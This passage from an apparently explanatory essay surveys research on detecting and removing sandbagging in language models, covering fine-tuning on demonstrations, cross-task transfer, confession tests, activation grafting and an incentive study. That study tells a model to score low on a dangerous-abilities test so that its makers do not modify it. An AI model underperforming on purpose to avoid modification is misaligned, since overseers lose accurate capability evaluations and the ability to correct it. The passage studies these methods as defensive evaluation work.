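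A tester can reduce this problem by training on one task and testing on another. After training on a single science answer, Cedar improved by 17 points on the security task and 41 at noughts and crosses, neither of which that answer could have taught. Oak showed almost no such transfer, because it was hiding its ability on only one kind of task. But the honest reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions after training on a coding answer, so improvement on a different task is useful evidence that a model was holding back but doesn't prove it.

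Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. To find out what a model can do, a developer can train it on a demonstration and test it again, without deciding whether unwillingness or poor prompting caused the low first score. Testers still need to know the cause if they want to find out whether the model is trying to mislead people.

The method also requires correct demonstrations, which may be impossible to produce for open-ended research. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, but it has nothing to strengthen if a model never does well. An agent that never acts is an extreme case of this problem. Demonstrations are more promising for such an agent because they show it what to do.

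If training on one demonstration got a motionless model to solve many kinds of problem, that would be good evidence that it had been capable all along. The trained model would be the closest practical equivalent of Putnam's convert, who gives up the ideology and starts to wince. Harding and Sharadin regard the trained model as strictly a different one, but they accept that when a little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

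Training that produces no improvement is harder to interpret. Like stillness in the lit room, it is strong evidence against ability only if most capable models would have responded. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals, so the success rate in their game could be misleading. They also studied only a handful of models, and both guilty models in the main game were made from the same original model.

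### Later attempts to unlock models

Later work on these models, *Did you lie? (2026)*, tested whether sandbagging models would admit to sandbagging when asked. The questions included whether the model had been trained to imitate a weaker one. The ordinary model that the red team had used to make Cedar and Oak wrongly said yes to 3 of 11 such questions, although three other ordinary models made no false confessions. A confession therefore means little unless the tester knows how often an honest model of the same kind would falsely confess.

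Another approach is to change a model's internal activity directly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities (2026)* adjusts selected parts of this activity to match a reference for honest performance. On eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, about as much as training did. It also worked on three models specialised in writing code, but on a general model that had to write code, it recovered little and made the output less fluent. The method may be hard to apply to a machine that has always been silent, if the reference has to come from the machine's own honest answers.

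*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms (2026)* compares several ways a model can come to underperform. Its 48 test models include some instructed to answer badly, some locked with a password and some that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning. The researchers used one set of science questions to choose where in each model to intervene. Interventions at the same places worked about as well on another set, so they were not merely supplying answers to particular questions.

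The researchers induced the underperformance in all these models themselves. The grafting study does not show whether its method would work on sandbagging that arose on its own.

*Propensities Please (2026)* uses incentives, as Tolman and Honzik did. It gives a model the goal of helping as many users as possible and tells it that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead its makers to modify it, so it should underperform. It then checks whether the model's score depends on how effective the model believes oversight to be. Because this method compares the model with itself, a tester doesn't need to know its best possible score. If the score changes with the belief, the model is able and inclined to hold back under those conditions, but a tester can't infer from this whether it held back in any other test.
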